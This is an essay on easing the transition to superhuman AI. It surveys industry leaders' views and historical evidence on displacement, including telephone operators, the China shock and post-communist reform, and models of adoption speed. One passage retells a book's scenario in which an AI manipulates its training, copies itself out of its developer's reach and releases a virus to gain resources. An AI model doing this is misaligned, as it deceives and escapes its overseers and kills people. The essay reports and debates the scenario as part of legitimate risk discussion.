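# Can the transition to superhuman AI be made less painful, and which features of the path matter?

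## What is the transition, and what could make it painful?

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders expect to succeed within a few years. The transition is the period from AI's first large effects on society until superhuman AI exists and institutions have adjusted to it. It may continue long after superhuman AI is built, because legislatures, schools and labour markets adjust slowly.

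The end state is the condition of the world after the transition. The transition cost is the harm people suffer on the way there, however good the end state turns out to be. A country could reach general prosperity after twenty terrible years, or become a comfortable dictatorship with little suffering along the way. Whether anyone can reduce this harm depends on path features, which are aspects of how people develop and spread AI that could differ even if the final technology were the same.

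Suppose developers need ten years to build software that can do everything an accountant does. On a gradual path, the software can do a tenth of the work after one year, two tenths after two, and so on. On a sudden path, it can do a tenth after one year, still only a tenth after nine, and all of it after ten. Someone choosing a degree after five years sees on the gradual path that software already does half of an accountant's work. On the sudden path, she sees a product that hasn't improved for four years, and she may reasonably train as an accountant.

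Capability pace is how fast the abilities of the best AI systems grow, and over the whole decade it is the same on both paths. The paths differ in continuity, which is whether abilities rise in small steps or in jumps, regardless of the total time taken. Adoption speed, a separate factor, is how fast firms, governments and people put AI to use, and it can cancel the difference between the paths. If accounting firms ignore the half-finished product and all install the complete one in year ten, accountants on the gradual path lose their work as abruptly as those on the sudden path. If firms take twenty years to adopt it, accountants on either path have time to retire or retrain.

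### The harms at stake

- Lost income and status. Displacement means workers losing their jobs because machines take over their tasks. People who keep their jobs can lose too if the labour share falls, that is, the fraction of national income that goes to workers as opposed to owners of capital.
- Deaths from accidents and attacks. An AI system may fail, or act against its operators' wishes, while it controls something dangerous. Criminals and terrorists may use AI to break into a hospital's network or design a pathogen. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make attacks harder to prevent because the developer cannot cut off a user.
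- Seizure of power. The culprit could be a government, an AI system, or a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time.
- War, most obviously between states that each fear the other's AI.
- Benefits that delay withholds. Pacing means deliberately limiting capability pace without stopping development. If superhuman AI would cure diseases, some people will die during the extra years.

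Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts the bad outcomes in much the same way in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He expects AI to help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers in the end, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and gives even a small charity round-the-clock security. But attackers may adopt it earlier. Any extra break-ins in the meantime would be a harm of the transition itself, since they would happen only because attackers adopted AI before defenders did.

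Barak guesses that if things go badly, no single disaster will be the cause. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, the public first blames AI for job losses and turns against it. Construction of data centres slows, and companies keep their scarce computing power for their richest clients. Then a terrorist group uses AI in a moderate-sized attack. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so the best systems run only inside laboratories and national security agencies. Rumours spread about what those systems can do. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

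Barak puts no probability on this chain and describes himself as an optimist. The chain is useful because it connects the harms. It runs from unemployment to a possible war, so counting each kind of harm separately would understate the damage a badly handled wave of displacement could do.

### Three people who expect a good end and a hard passage

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. A national security adviser would worry about what the country itself wants, who might hire it to destroy things, who might use it to seize power, how it would affect jobs and the distribution of wealth, and what side effects such rapid change would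 have. Amodei expects the coming years to be "impossibly hard", but he thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and he expects "a hugely better world on the other side".

In the part on jobs, he writes that speed alone does not stop a labour market from recovering eventually, but that it implies "the short-term transition will be unusually painful compared to past technologies", because people and labour markets react slowly. He separates the pace of AI progress from its social effects. He thinks AI more capable than everyone might be one or two years away, while disrupting half of entry-level white-collar jobs could take one to five. He also worries about the technology itself, because AI covers most of the abilities that a displaced worker might fall back on, and developers close its gaps within months. A slower path would spread those problems over more years without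 removing them.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is calmer. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he accepts that there will be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", and that "some things will go really wrong". But he also points to people's capacity to adapt, and to a world growing rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He thinks living through the transition will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He describes exponential progress as "one smooth curve" that seems vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back.

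Altman's last argument is about continuity, which isn't enough to support his conclusion, because an exponential curve is smooth however steep it gets. The same essay describes an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, and Altman imagines a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Progress that fast could be continuous and still leave courts, unions and school systems far behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more bluntly, in *Thanks For the Memos*, that Altman was trying to persuade people that everything will be fine when by default it will not be.

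Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI network SingularityNET, has worked for decades on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person. He told the journalist John Koetsier in *AGI in 3 to 8 years* that he is a big optimist about life after superhuman AI arrives, but "more worried about the path there". He said that eight or ten years is a blip in history, but was longer than his two small children had been alive. During those years he expects AI to make jobs obsolete and disrupt supply chains in a world that already handles its problems badly, and he expects poorer countries to be hit hardest. In an opinion piece, *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems*, he warned that the period "could be brutal" without careful handling, and described a "lost generation" of mid-career workers who would lose their jobs before they had time to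 learn new ones. He added that too many revolutionaries have asked people to endure hardship for the promise of a better afterlife.

In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel placed the biggest risks, "both for short-term human suffering and existential risks", between the first human-level AGI and the first superintelligence. He expects perhaps six to twelve months to pass before machines are well above human level. During that time, people would be fighting to control systems about as clever as themselves. The lost generation, by contrast, could appear well before AGI does. The two problems might also need different remedies, since income support helps a lawyer who has lost their job but doesn't reduce the danger from several heads of state each controlling an early AGI.

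None of this makes Goertzel want to slow down. When Shapira offered him an imaginary dial that would halve the time to every research breakthrough, he said he would turn it up, because his own decentralised project would speed up along with everyone else's and he expects it to reach AGI first. Years earlier he had described the harm of caution by saying that anyone who holds back beneficial AGI over speculative concerns is "killing my grandma".

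Amodei, Altman and Goertzel agree on the outline of the transition but disagree about what makes it hard or easy. Amodei stresses pace, Altman takes comfort from smoothness and new wealth, and Goertzel cares most about economic support and who has control. All three lead organisations that build AI, which is a reason to discount their confidence about the end state. Their admissions about the transition are less convenient for them, though warning about powerful AI also advertises its power.

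### Criteria for judging a path

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn treat the subject more systematically in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They assume that superintelligence is coming this century and ask what a good approach to it would look like. They consider how the unusual circumstances should shift the priorities of people who start from very different values, without picking a moral theory themselves, and they present their answers as a list of desirable qualities. Several of these directly concern the transition.

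"Non-turbulence" means avoiding "excessive efficiency losses from chaos and conflict" while political systems stay stable and adapt. In a turbulent transition, existing agreements could weaken, long-range planning could get harder, and legislators could rush through bad rules or fall behind events. Bostrom and colleagues say the efficiency losses could be temporary reductions in welfare or a greater risk of worse long-term outcomes.

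Bostrom and colleagues use "continuity" to mean enough social order for people to make deals and rely on safety nets, together with limits on two kinds of upheaval. The term does not refer to whether AI improves in jumps. The first kind of upheaval is "concentration", in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal. The second is "permutation", a reshuffle in which a person's future position depends less on her present one. AI that replaces labour would tend to cause concentration, because capital income is less evenly spread than wages. Rapid technical change would tend to cause permutation, as some people make lucky bets and others' skills lose value. Bostrom and colleagues offer these mechanisms but no estimates, and admit that they cannot fully justify the claim that extreme versions of either are more likely with advanced AI.

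"Universal benefit" requires that everyone alive at the transition get a share of the gains, since everyone bears the risk. This includes, for example, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Paying everyone $40,000 a year out of 5 per cent of world output would take an economy 50 to 75 times the size of 2017's, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson thinks doublings could come every year or every month once human-level machines exist. Altman's hope that new wealth will pay for new policies depends on how soon such growth arrives and whether it comes before the job losses.

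Two more items on the list are in tension. Under "expeditious progress", safe superintelligence should arrive soon enough for people now alive to benefit, perhaps by living much longer. Under "speed and decisiveness", governments should be able to decide and act quickly or, failing that, have "a capacity to moderate the pace of developments" so that slower decisions still work. Slowing development can thus substitute for fast government, but it delays the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues don't say how much delay is acceptable. They want less turbulence "other things equal", which doesn't settle the hard cases, where reducing turbulence means giving up something else.

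### How the passage can fix the end

A laid-off accountant's lost wages are a harm of the transition, even if she never earns them back. But if a group uses AI to take control of a country during the transition and nobody can ever remove that group, its rule is part of the end state, and it would be a mistake to count the coup as a temporary harm. The same is true of a war that leaves one side permanently in command.

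In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that decisions made during the transition could set the course of the future indefinitely, yet people have always been bad at describing the ideal society. He therefore proposes aiming for a "viatopia", which he defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants still knows that a good education will help. Similarly, a society that hasn't agreed on a long-term goal might still want material abundance, very low levels of catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

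MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks the destination first, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problem and then the next. He objects that protopianism could encourage people to take short-term wins at the expense of humanity's long-term prospects. That objection also applies to efforts to make the transition less painful. In Barak's example, restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies might prevent attacks, but it would also give those few users an advantage over everyone else. This tradeoff particularly worries Barak because he would not call a future good if a small unelected group ran it, however well off people were.

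The formal definition of viatopia is hard to apply. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, and nobody can measure either quantity. MacAskill also defines an "outcome" as a society's whole history, so the path to a future is part of the outcome. Someone could therefore hold that a future reached through a dictatorship can never be near-best, even if the dictator rules kindly and then retires.

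### Two reasons to reject the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In the book's illustrative story, as Barak retells it, an AI called Sable manipulates its own training, copies itself out of its developer's reach and releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an easier transition would give people a few pleasant years before they all died, and the priority should be that nobody builds superhuman AI before people know how to control it.

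Barak replies that today's models fail at things related to their task, by cutting corners or ignoring common-sense limits, and do not secretly pursue some unrelated goal. He expects warning signs if that changes. Amodei accepts that loss of control is a real risk but rejects the claim that it is inevitable. Neither reply settles the matter, because Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about systems far stronger than today's, and Barak concedes that hidden scheming gets harder to test for as models improve. The more weight someone gives Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, the less they should care about making the transition less painful and the more they should care about whether to go through with it.

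The opposite objection is that AI will not be so exceptional. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and is not a separate species of intelligence. Narayanan's slides on the same theme distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into products, and the diffusion of those products as people and organisations change how they work. A large advance in what models can do therefore need not change the economy to the same degree. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to cause harms, such as inequality, that earlier technologies caused under capitalism. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal, and they recommend building resilience instead.

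The economist Tyler Cowen shares part of this view. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July 2026, he was willing to accept very powerful AI but saw "a continuum rather than a discrete point". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their choice of precedent. It argues that AI resembles the smartphone, search and social media more than the personal computer, and that those three took years to spread, not the decades Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will be adopted, and both sides base their case on the record of earlier technologies.

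## What did earlier economic upheavals cost the people who lived through them?

The Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent because it eventually made nearly everyone in Britain richer, but the gains took a long time to reach workers. When Friedrich Engels described the condition of the English working class in 1845, output had been rising for decades, yet an average wage bought little more than it had two generations earlier.

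### Engels' pause and the handloom weavers

The economic historian Robert Allen named this lag after Engels. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) compares the standard estimates of British output per worker with those of the real wage, which is the wage adjusted for prices. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Over the whole period, real wages rose by about 150 per cent and output per worker by about 177 per cent, so wages had nearly caught up by 1900. But someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 was fifty-five before wages began to keep pace.

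Allen explains the pause with a model in which output depends on labour, capital, land and technology, and savings come from property owners' income. New machines make capital more valuable, so the profit rate rises. In his data it rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Meanwhile, labour's share of income fell from about 60 per cent to around half, and it didn't recover until about 1900. Owners reinvest their profits, but they take decades to build all the mills and machines that the new technology can use. Once they have, wages rise in line with productivity. If Allen is right, a heavy tax on profits to relieve the poor might have prolonged the pause, because profits funded the investment that eventually ended it.

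Other historians dispute the data or the cause. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's series, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Nicholas Crafts accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but denies that the labour share fell much. His argument depends on which prices we use to measure wages. If cloth gets cheaper and bread doesn't, a spinner's wage can buy far more cloth and no more bread. Crafts finds that wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced. He concludes that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving technology badly hurting the labour share "must look elsewhere". Allen's own check using the prices of the time shows the labour share falling by only five points, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841.

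A third explanation for the pause is bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high until 1846. If so, Parliament could have shortened the pause by letting in cheap grain. Allen thinks these events were incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them, but that doesn't prove they had no effect.

The averages also hide what happened to people whose trade disappeared. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the 1860s. A weaver's weekly pay fell from about twenty shillings early in the century to about eight by 1820 and perhaps six in the 1830s. Much of that fall came before power looms were common. Mills had about 14,000 of them in 1820 and 250,000 in 1850. Handweaving was easy to learn, so people with no better prospects kept joining the trade even as pay fell. Parliament rejected a minimum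 wage for weavers in 1808, and a royal commission that reported in 1841 offered them little.

New workers kept entering weaving, even though forty years was long enough for most of the weavers of 1800 to retire or die without being replaced. Slow adoption spares people only if newcomers see the decline coming and can find other work.

### The telephone operators

American telephone operators lost their work far more suddenly. In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs connected calls by hand at switchboards, most of them for AT&T, the dominant telephone company. Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls. Engineers took two or three years to prepare an exchange for dialling and a few minutes to switch it over.

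*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dated these switches from company records and thousands of local newspaper articles. It compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. Bigger cities tended to switch first, which the comparison accounts for, but the timing was also partly luck. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until 1939. Following individual women was harder, because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to trace about 27,000 operators to the next census, and compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

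Women who were already operators suffered most. Ten years later, those in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points (about a third) less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still had jobs of some kind were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch. Of 78 displaced operators the US Women's Bureau surveyed in two cities at the time, 51 had work a year later, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

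The next generation did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched, but Feigenbaum and Gross find no fall in the share of young women with jobs. Women in their early twenties often became typists and secretaries on similar pay, while teenagers more often took lower-paid restaurant jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had never employed a secretary, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired.

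The finding that employment did not fall is weaker than it sounds, because the number of jobs lost equalled less than 1 per cent of all young women and the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of that size. The wage data are rougher and cannot rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction. The growth in other occupations is better evidence that the young women found work.

How much harm the switch did depended on local conditions. Employment among young women did fall afterward in the cities the Great Depression hit hardest. It also tended to fall in manufacturing cities, where most of the available jobs went to men.

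Each city switched to dial telephones abruptly, but the national rollout took almost sixty years and ended only in 1978. Up to 40 per cent of telephone operators left each year anyway, so a company with two years' notice could have cut many jobs without firing anyone. Some displaced operators, especially older ones, moved to another city. Feigenbaum and Gross plausibly conclude that workers with the least time to adjust lose the most. But they compare cities that had switched with cities that hadn't, so their evidence doesn't show what would have happened if the whole country had switched at once.

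### Chinese imports and American factory towns

Operators were a small part of the workforce in every city, but in some towns that made furniture or textiles, a large part depended on one industry. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes the long upheaval that began in such towns in the early 2000s, after the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations and China joined the World Trade Organization. China's share of the American market for manufactured goods rose from 2 per cent in 2000 to almost 8 per cent in 2007.

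Economists had expected the harm to spread thinly, because if laid-off furniture workers could easily move to another city or industry, North Carolina would suffer little more than Houston. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) tested this by comparing commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. It scored each zone by the growth of Chinese imports in every industry, weighted by that industry's share of local jobs. A zone scored high if, for example, many of its residents made furniture while imports of Chinese furniture were growing quickly.

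The surge levelled off around 2010, but the damage was still visible in 2019. Over the whole period, Chinese competition cut the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline. Lower overall employment accounted for 86 per cent of that loss, so other work had replaced very few of the missing factory jobs. Only immigrants and native-born people aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers. Government payments rose a little, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, but replaced very little of the lost income.

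These figures compare zones that faced more competition with zones that faced less, so they do not measure the effect on the whole country. Cheaper goods benefited shoppers everywhere, and in most models the United States gains slightly overall. But even with generous estimates of that benefit, Autor and colleagues calculate that many zones ended up poorer in absolute terms.

A later study, *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individuals through employers' records from 2000 to 2019. It found that after 2010 the exposed zones regained all the jobs they had lost and then added more. The new jobs went mainly to young adults who had been children when China joined the World Trade Organization, and to immigrants taking their first American job. According to *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic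 Research, moves by factory workers into other sectors account for only 14 per cent of the fall in manufacturing employment. By 2019, 62 per cent of the net job growth was in the lowest-paid third of work. Job totals could therefore make a furniture town appear to have recovered even if its former furniture workers had not.

The loss also depended on what people had earned before. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2013) shows that well-paid workers in exposed industries changed employers with very little loss of earnings, while low-paid workers found it much harder. It also shows that workers in those industries were more likely to end up on public disability benefits.

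A slow decline can do lasting damage too. American coal mining began to decline around 1980 and kept shrinking for decades, and employment in coal regions was still depressed more than 25 years later. Chinese competition had larger effects, but the two episodes differed in much besides pace, so comparing them is only a partial test of how much speed mattered. Demand for what a country sells also made a difference. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States, and they also greatly expanded their exports to China.

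### What a layoff does to one person

Older workers did badly even while new jobs were opening nearby, partly because of what they lost with their old jobs. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used administrative records to follow long-serving workers who left distressed firms. Their long-term losses averaged 25 per cent of earnings a year and began to build up before they left. The size of the loss depended more on the local labour market and the worker's old industry than on age or sex, which made little difference.

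These workers had more to lose than most, since people who stay with a firm for years build up skills and seniority that another employer won't pay for. Estimated losses for broader groups are smaller. *Long-Term Effects of Job Displacement*, which uses a long-running household survey, reports that workers' earnings were down 25 per cent in the year after a layoff or plant closure and about 9 per cent six or more years later. Among workers in Washington state who lost their jobs in the Great Recession, earnings were down 16 per cent after five years.

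Much of the lasting loss in the household survey came from losing a second or third job. People who avoided another layoff got back to within 1 per cent of their expected earnings. This matters for AI because an accountant who retrains as a compliance officer may recover well if compliance remains human work for twenty years, but badly if software takes over that job too after three years.

Layoffs also do more harm when many people are looking for work at once. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that an American man who lost his job in a mass layoff went on to lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of his previous earnings over the rest of his career if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. This is better evidence for spreading job losses out over time than the three cases above, although it concerns recessions and not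 new technology.

Losing a job shortened some workers' lives. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that among Pennsylvania men who had held their jobs for a long time, death rates rose by 50 to 100 per cent in the year after they lost them. The effect shrank but was still present twenty years later, and it implied that a man laid off at forty would die a year or more earlier.

### Fast and slow reform after communism

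After 1989, more than twenty-five countries in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union replaced central planning with markets, at very different speeds. If layoffs can kill, we would expect this upheaval to have caused many deaths. In Russia, male life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994.

In a 2009 article in *The Lancet*, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed part of these deaths on rapid mass privatisation, which they defined as transferring at least a quarter of a country's large state firms to private owners within two years. Using data from 1989 to 2002, they estimated that mass privatisation raised death rates among working-age men by 12.8 per cent in the short run. Unemployment was a likely cause, because Soviet factories often provided clinics and housing as well as wages. The association disappeared in countries where more than 45 per cent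 of people belonged to a church, union, club or other social organisation. The researchers took this as a sign that social ties had protected people.

John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied that the result did not hold up when they recalculated which countries were mass privatisers, allowed a short delay between the policy and the deaths, or accounted for trends already under way in each country. They also looked at regions within Russia and found no sign that privatisation had raised mortality in the early 1990s. In 2013, Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller proposed a different cause. They argued that Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had kept many heavy drinkers alive in the late 1980s, and that the postponed deaths came after it ended, just as the economy was changing.

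In 2017 a team that included King compared Russian towns that depended on a single industry, and found higher mortality among working-age men where privatisation had been fast. Comparing towns in one country avoids many of the problems of comparing Russia with Slovenia, though the towns that privatised quickly may still have differed from the slower ones in other ways. Rapid privatisation may well have caused deaths in towns like these, but the figure of 12.8 per cent for the whole region is much less certain.

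Defenders of rapid reform point to Poland. In January 1990 its finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, freed most prices, cut subsidies and opened the country to trade almost at once. Output fell by nearly a fifth in two years, and unemployment passed 16 per cent by the end of 1993. But growth returned in 1992, and Poland regained its 1989 level of output before any other country in the region. Ukraine put off serious reform. Its inflation exceeded 10,000 per cent in 1993, and its economy shrank every year until 2000. Oleh Havrylyshyn, Xiaofan Meng and Marian Tupy, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in 2016, found that fast reformers across the region ended up richer and freer than slow ones.

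Poland also had advantages that Ukraine lacked, including a large private farming sector and a good chance of joining the European Union. And it moved fast only on some reforms, freeing prices within weeks but taking years to sell its large state firms, so Stuckler's argument is compatible with Balcerowicz's record. A speed that is sensible for one reform may be reckless for another, particularly one that removes people's jobs before anyone has built a welfare system to replace what their factories provided.

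Estonia and Latvia both reformed quickly and are now prosperous democracies, but male life expectancy in both fell by several years in the early 1990s. A study that judged the two countries by their incomes in 2015 would count them as successes and leave out the men who died. Later growth could not make up for their families' loss, whether the reforms or something else caused the deaths.

### Somewhere else to go

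In all these cases, people kept an advantage in most other work. Dial telephones could not type letters or wait on tables, and a Chinese factory could not nurse a patient in North Carolina. Young women who would have become operators, and young adults in furniture towns, found work because employers still needed people for other jobs. Superhuman AI could do much of that other work too, including many of the new tasks that employers might invent for people. The reassuring finding about the next generation therefore applies least well to superhuman AI. It fits the early transition, when AI does only some jobs, much better than the end.

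The losses of people already in a trade are a safer guide, because they come from things AI won't change, such as age, a mortgage, and skills that only one employer values. The old numbers may understate the losses from AI, because telephone operators made up only about 2 per cent of working women in 1920. If Amodei is right about entry-level white-collar jobs, AI will put far more people in competition for the remaining work.

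The switch to dial telephones created little new wealth with which to compensate the operators. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, and telephone companies often raised their rates after a switch. AI may create much more wealth, which could favour today's workers. But British output also grew during Engels' pause, and most workers gained little from it for decades.

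There is little evidence on how the speed of an upheaval affects the people who live through it. The studies of operators and factory towns compare people who suffered a shock with people who mostly escaped it, not the same shock at two different speeds. The post-communist countries chose different speeds, but for reasons that also affected how well they did. To vary the pace of automation while holding everything else fixed, economists have to use a model.

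## If the same jobs are automated in the end, does slower adoption do less harm?

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two versions of an economy in which AI ends up doing the same work. Firms take 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual use of AI in one version, and 4.4 years in the other. The speed matters largely because instructors, training places and job counsellors are scarce, and governments and firms need time to add more, so when many workers lose their jobs at once, they have to wait for help. The difference would matter much less if every displaced worker could retrain and start a new job within a fixed time.

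### The queue for retraining

Adoption in the model follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. If a is the share of the eventual automation that firms have already carried out, it grows at a yearly rate of

κ × a × (1 − a)

where κ (kappa) sets the speed. Adoption is fastest at the halfway point and slower at either end. Getting from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4/κ years, so the slow path has κ = 0.3 and the fast path has κ = 1.

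Levy Yeyati assumes, as a scenario rather than a forecast, that AI eventually takes over 35 per cent of all work. Workers then lose their jobs at a rate of 0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a), where a is the share of adoption completed and κ sets its speed. The rate peaks at 0.35κ/4 when adoption is half complete, which is 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75 per cent on the fast one. On both paths, 31.5 per cent of the workforce lose their jobs in total, rather than 35 per cent, because a tenth of the automation happens before the comparison begins.

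The number of people who get through retraining and into new work each year depends on how many are trying, U, and on the most that the system can handle, Z:

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here ρ (rho) is the rate at which people would get through if there were no crowding. Levy Yeyati takes a value of 1.26 a year from the records of American federal training programmes, which means that getting through would take nine and a half months on average.

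Suppose the system can place at most 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, the same as the slow path's peak. If 2 per cent of the workforce is in the queue, it places 1.6 per cent a year, and the average wait is about fifteen months. If the queue grows fivefold, to 10 per cent, placements rise to only 2.6 per cent a year, and the average wait is nearly four years.

A displaced worker stays in the queue until she finds work or accepts an opportunity to leave the labour force, for instance through disability benefit or early retirement. These opportunities arise at random, about once every three and a half years, and she accepts one if leaving is worth more to her than staying. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because she expects a longer wait and then lower pay, as many others finish retraining around the same time and compete for the same jobs.

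Levy Yeyati adjusts the model so that 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slow path. That figure comes from a January 2024 survey of Americans who had lost their jobs, in which the share out of the labour force was about 4 per cent for people under 35 and 18 per cent for those aged 55 to 67. It is a rough proxy for permanent exit, since the survey recorded people's status at a single point and some may have returned later. He bases the strength of workers' response to worse prospects on research on extended unemployment benefits after the 2008 financial crisis.

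### What the extra speed costs

On either path, 315 of every 1,000 people in the workforce lose their jobs. About 82 of them (26 per cent) never return to work if adoption is fast, compared with about 25 if it is slow.

The fast path also delivers the productivity gain sooner, by about six years on average. Levy Yeyati calculates that, judged by output alone, AI must raise labour productivity by 12.0 per cent for the earlier gain to outweigh the damage. Of that, 8.1 points offset the lost output of the people who leave, and 3.8 points offset time in the queue.

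The productivity gain needed to justify the fast path is lower, at 7.2 per cent, when the measure is welfare rather than output, because people outside the labour force can use their time to rest, look after children or work on their own homes. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58 per cent of the lost earnings, a figure that the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais estimated by offering job applicants different combinations of hours and pay. Two scenarios based on OECD research imply productivity gains of about 4 and 9 per cent over ten years. The 9 per cent gain would justify the fast path on welfare but not on output, and the 4 per cent gain would justify it on neither.

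Firms have little reason to take the queue into account. One extra layoff at the slow path's peak costs 2.51 years of average earnings. Of that, 1.22 years is the laid-off worker's own loss, and 1.29 years falls on people who must wait longer behind her. Five years after the peak, an extra layoff would cost others only 0.46 years of earnings. These figures discount future losses at 4 per cent a year, which alone would reduce 1.29 only to about 1.06, so most of the fall comes from a shorter queue. Even an employer that fully compensated the worker for her own loss could therefore choose to automate at the peak when waiting would be better for society.

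We might expect speed to do the most harm where retraining is scarcest. In fact, the gain needed to justify the fast path first rises and then falls as capacity shrinks:

| Most people the system can place each year (share of workforce) | Gain needed for welfare to break even | Gain needed for output to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
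| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

With plenty of retraining capacity, the queue stays fairly short even on the fast path. When capacity is 1.31 per cent, faster adoption raises permanent exit from 24.4 to 45.3 per cent of displaced workers. When capacity is lower still, so many people give up even on the slow path that faster adoption adds fewer exits. A country with hardly any retraining would therefore lose a large share of its displaced workers at either speed, even though the figures at the bottom of the table are lower.

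### Debt, slow moves and age

Three earlier studies also recommend slower adoption, though none of their arguments depends on a shortage of training places. All three recommend a temporary tax on automation.

Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024) starts with displaced workers' trouble borrowing. Suppose a laid-off clerk expects to earn well again in three years but has no savings and can't get a bank loan. She might give up $150 of her income in three years for $100 today. Her employer can borrow at 4 per cent, so it treats $100 today as worth only about $112 in three years. If it automated later, she would have more income when she most needs it, and the delay would cost the owners less than it was worth to her. The employer doesn't count her gain when it decides how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that firms automate too fast, even from the point of view of a government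 that doesn't care about inequality.

In their simulation of the American economy, the best policy slows automation so that it reaches the halfway point in 22 years instead of 16. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent. Overall welfare rises by 0.20 per cent. This gain is small and uncertain, since Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in a working paper with the same title, had put it at 4 per cent. Yet giving workers in automated occupations the same help through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 each, far more than the United States spends on its comparable programme for workers harmed by trade.

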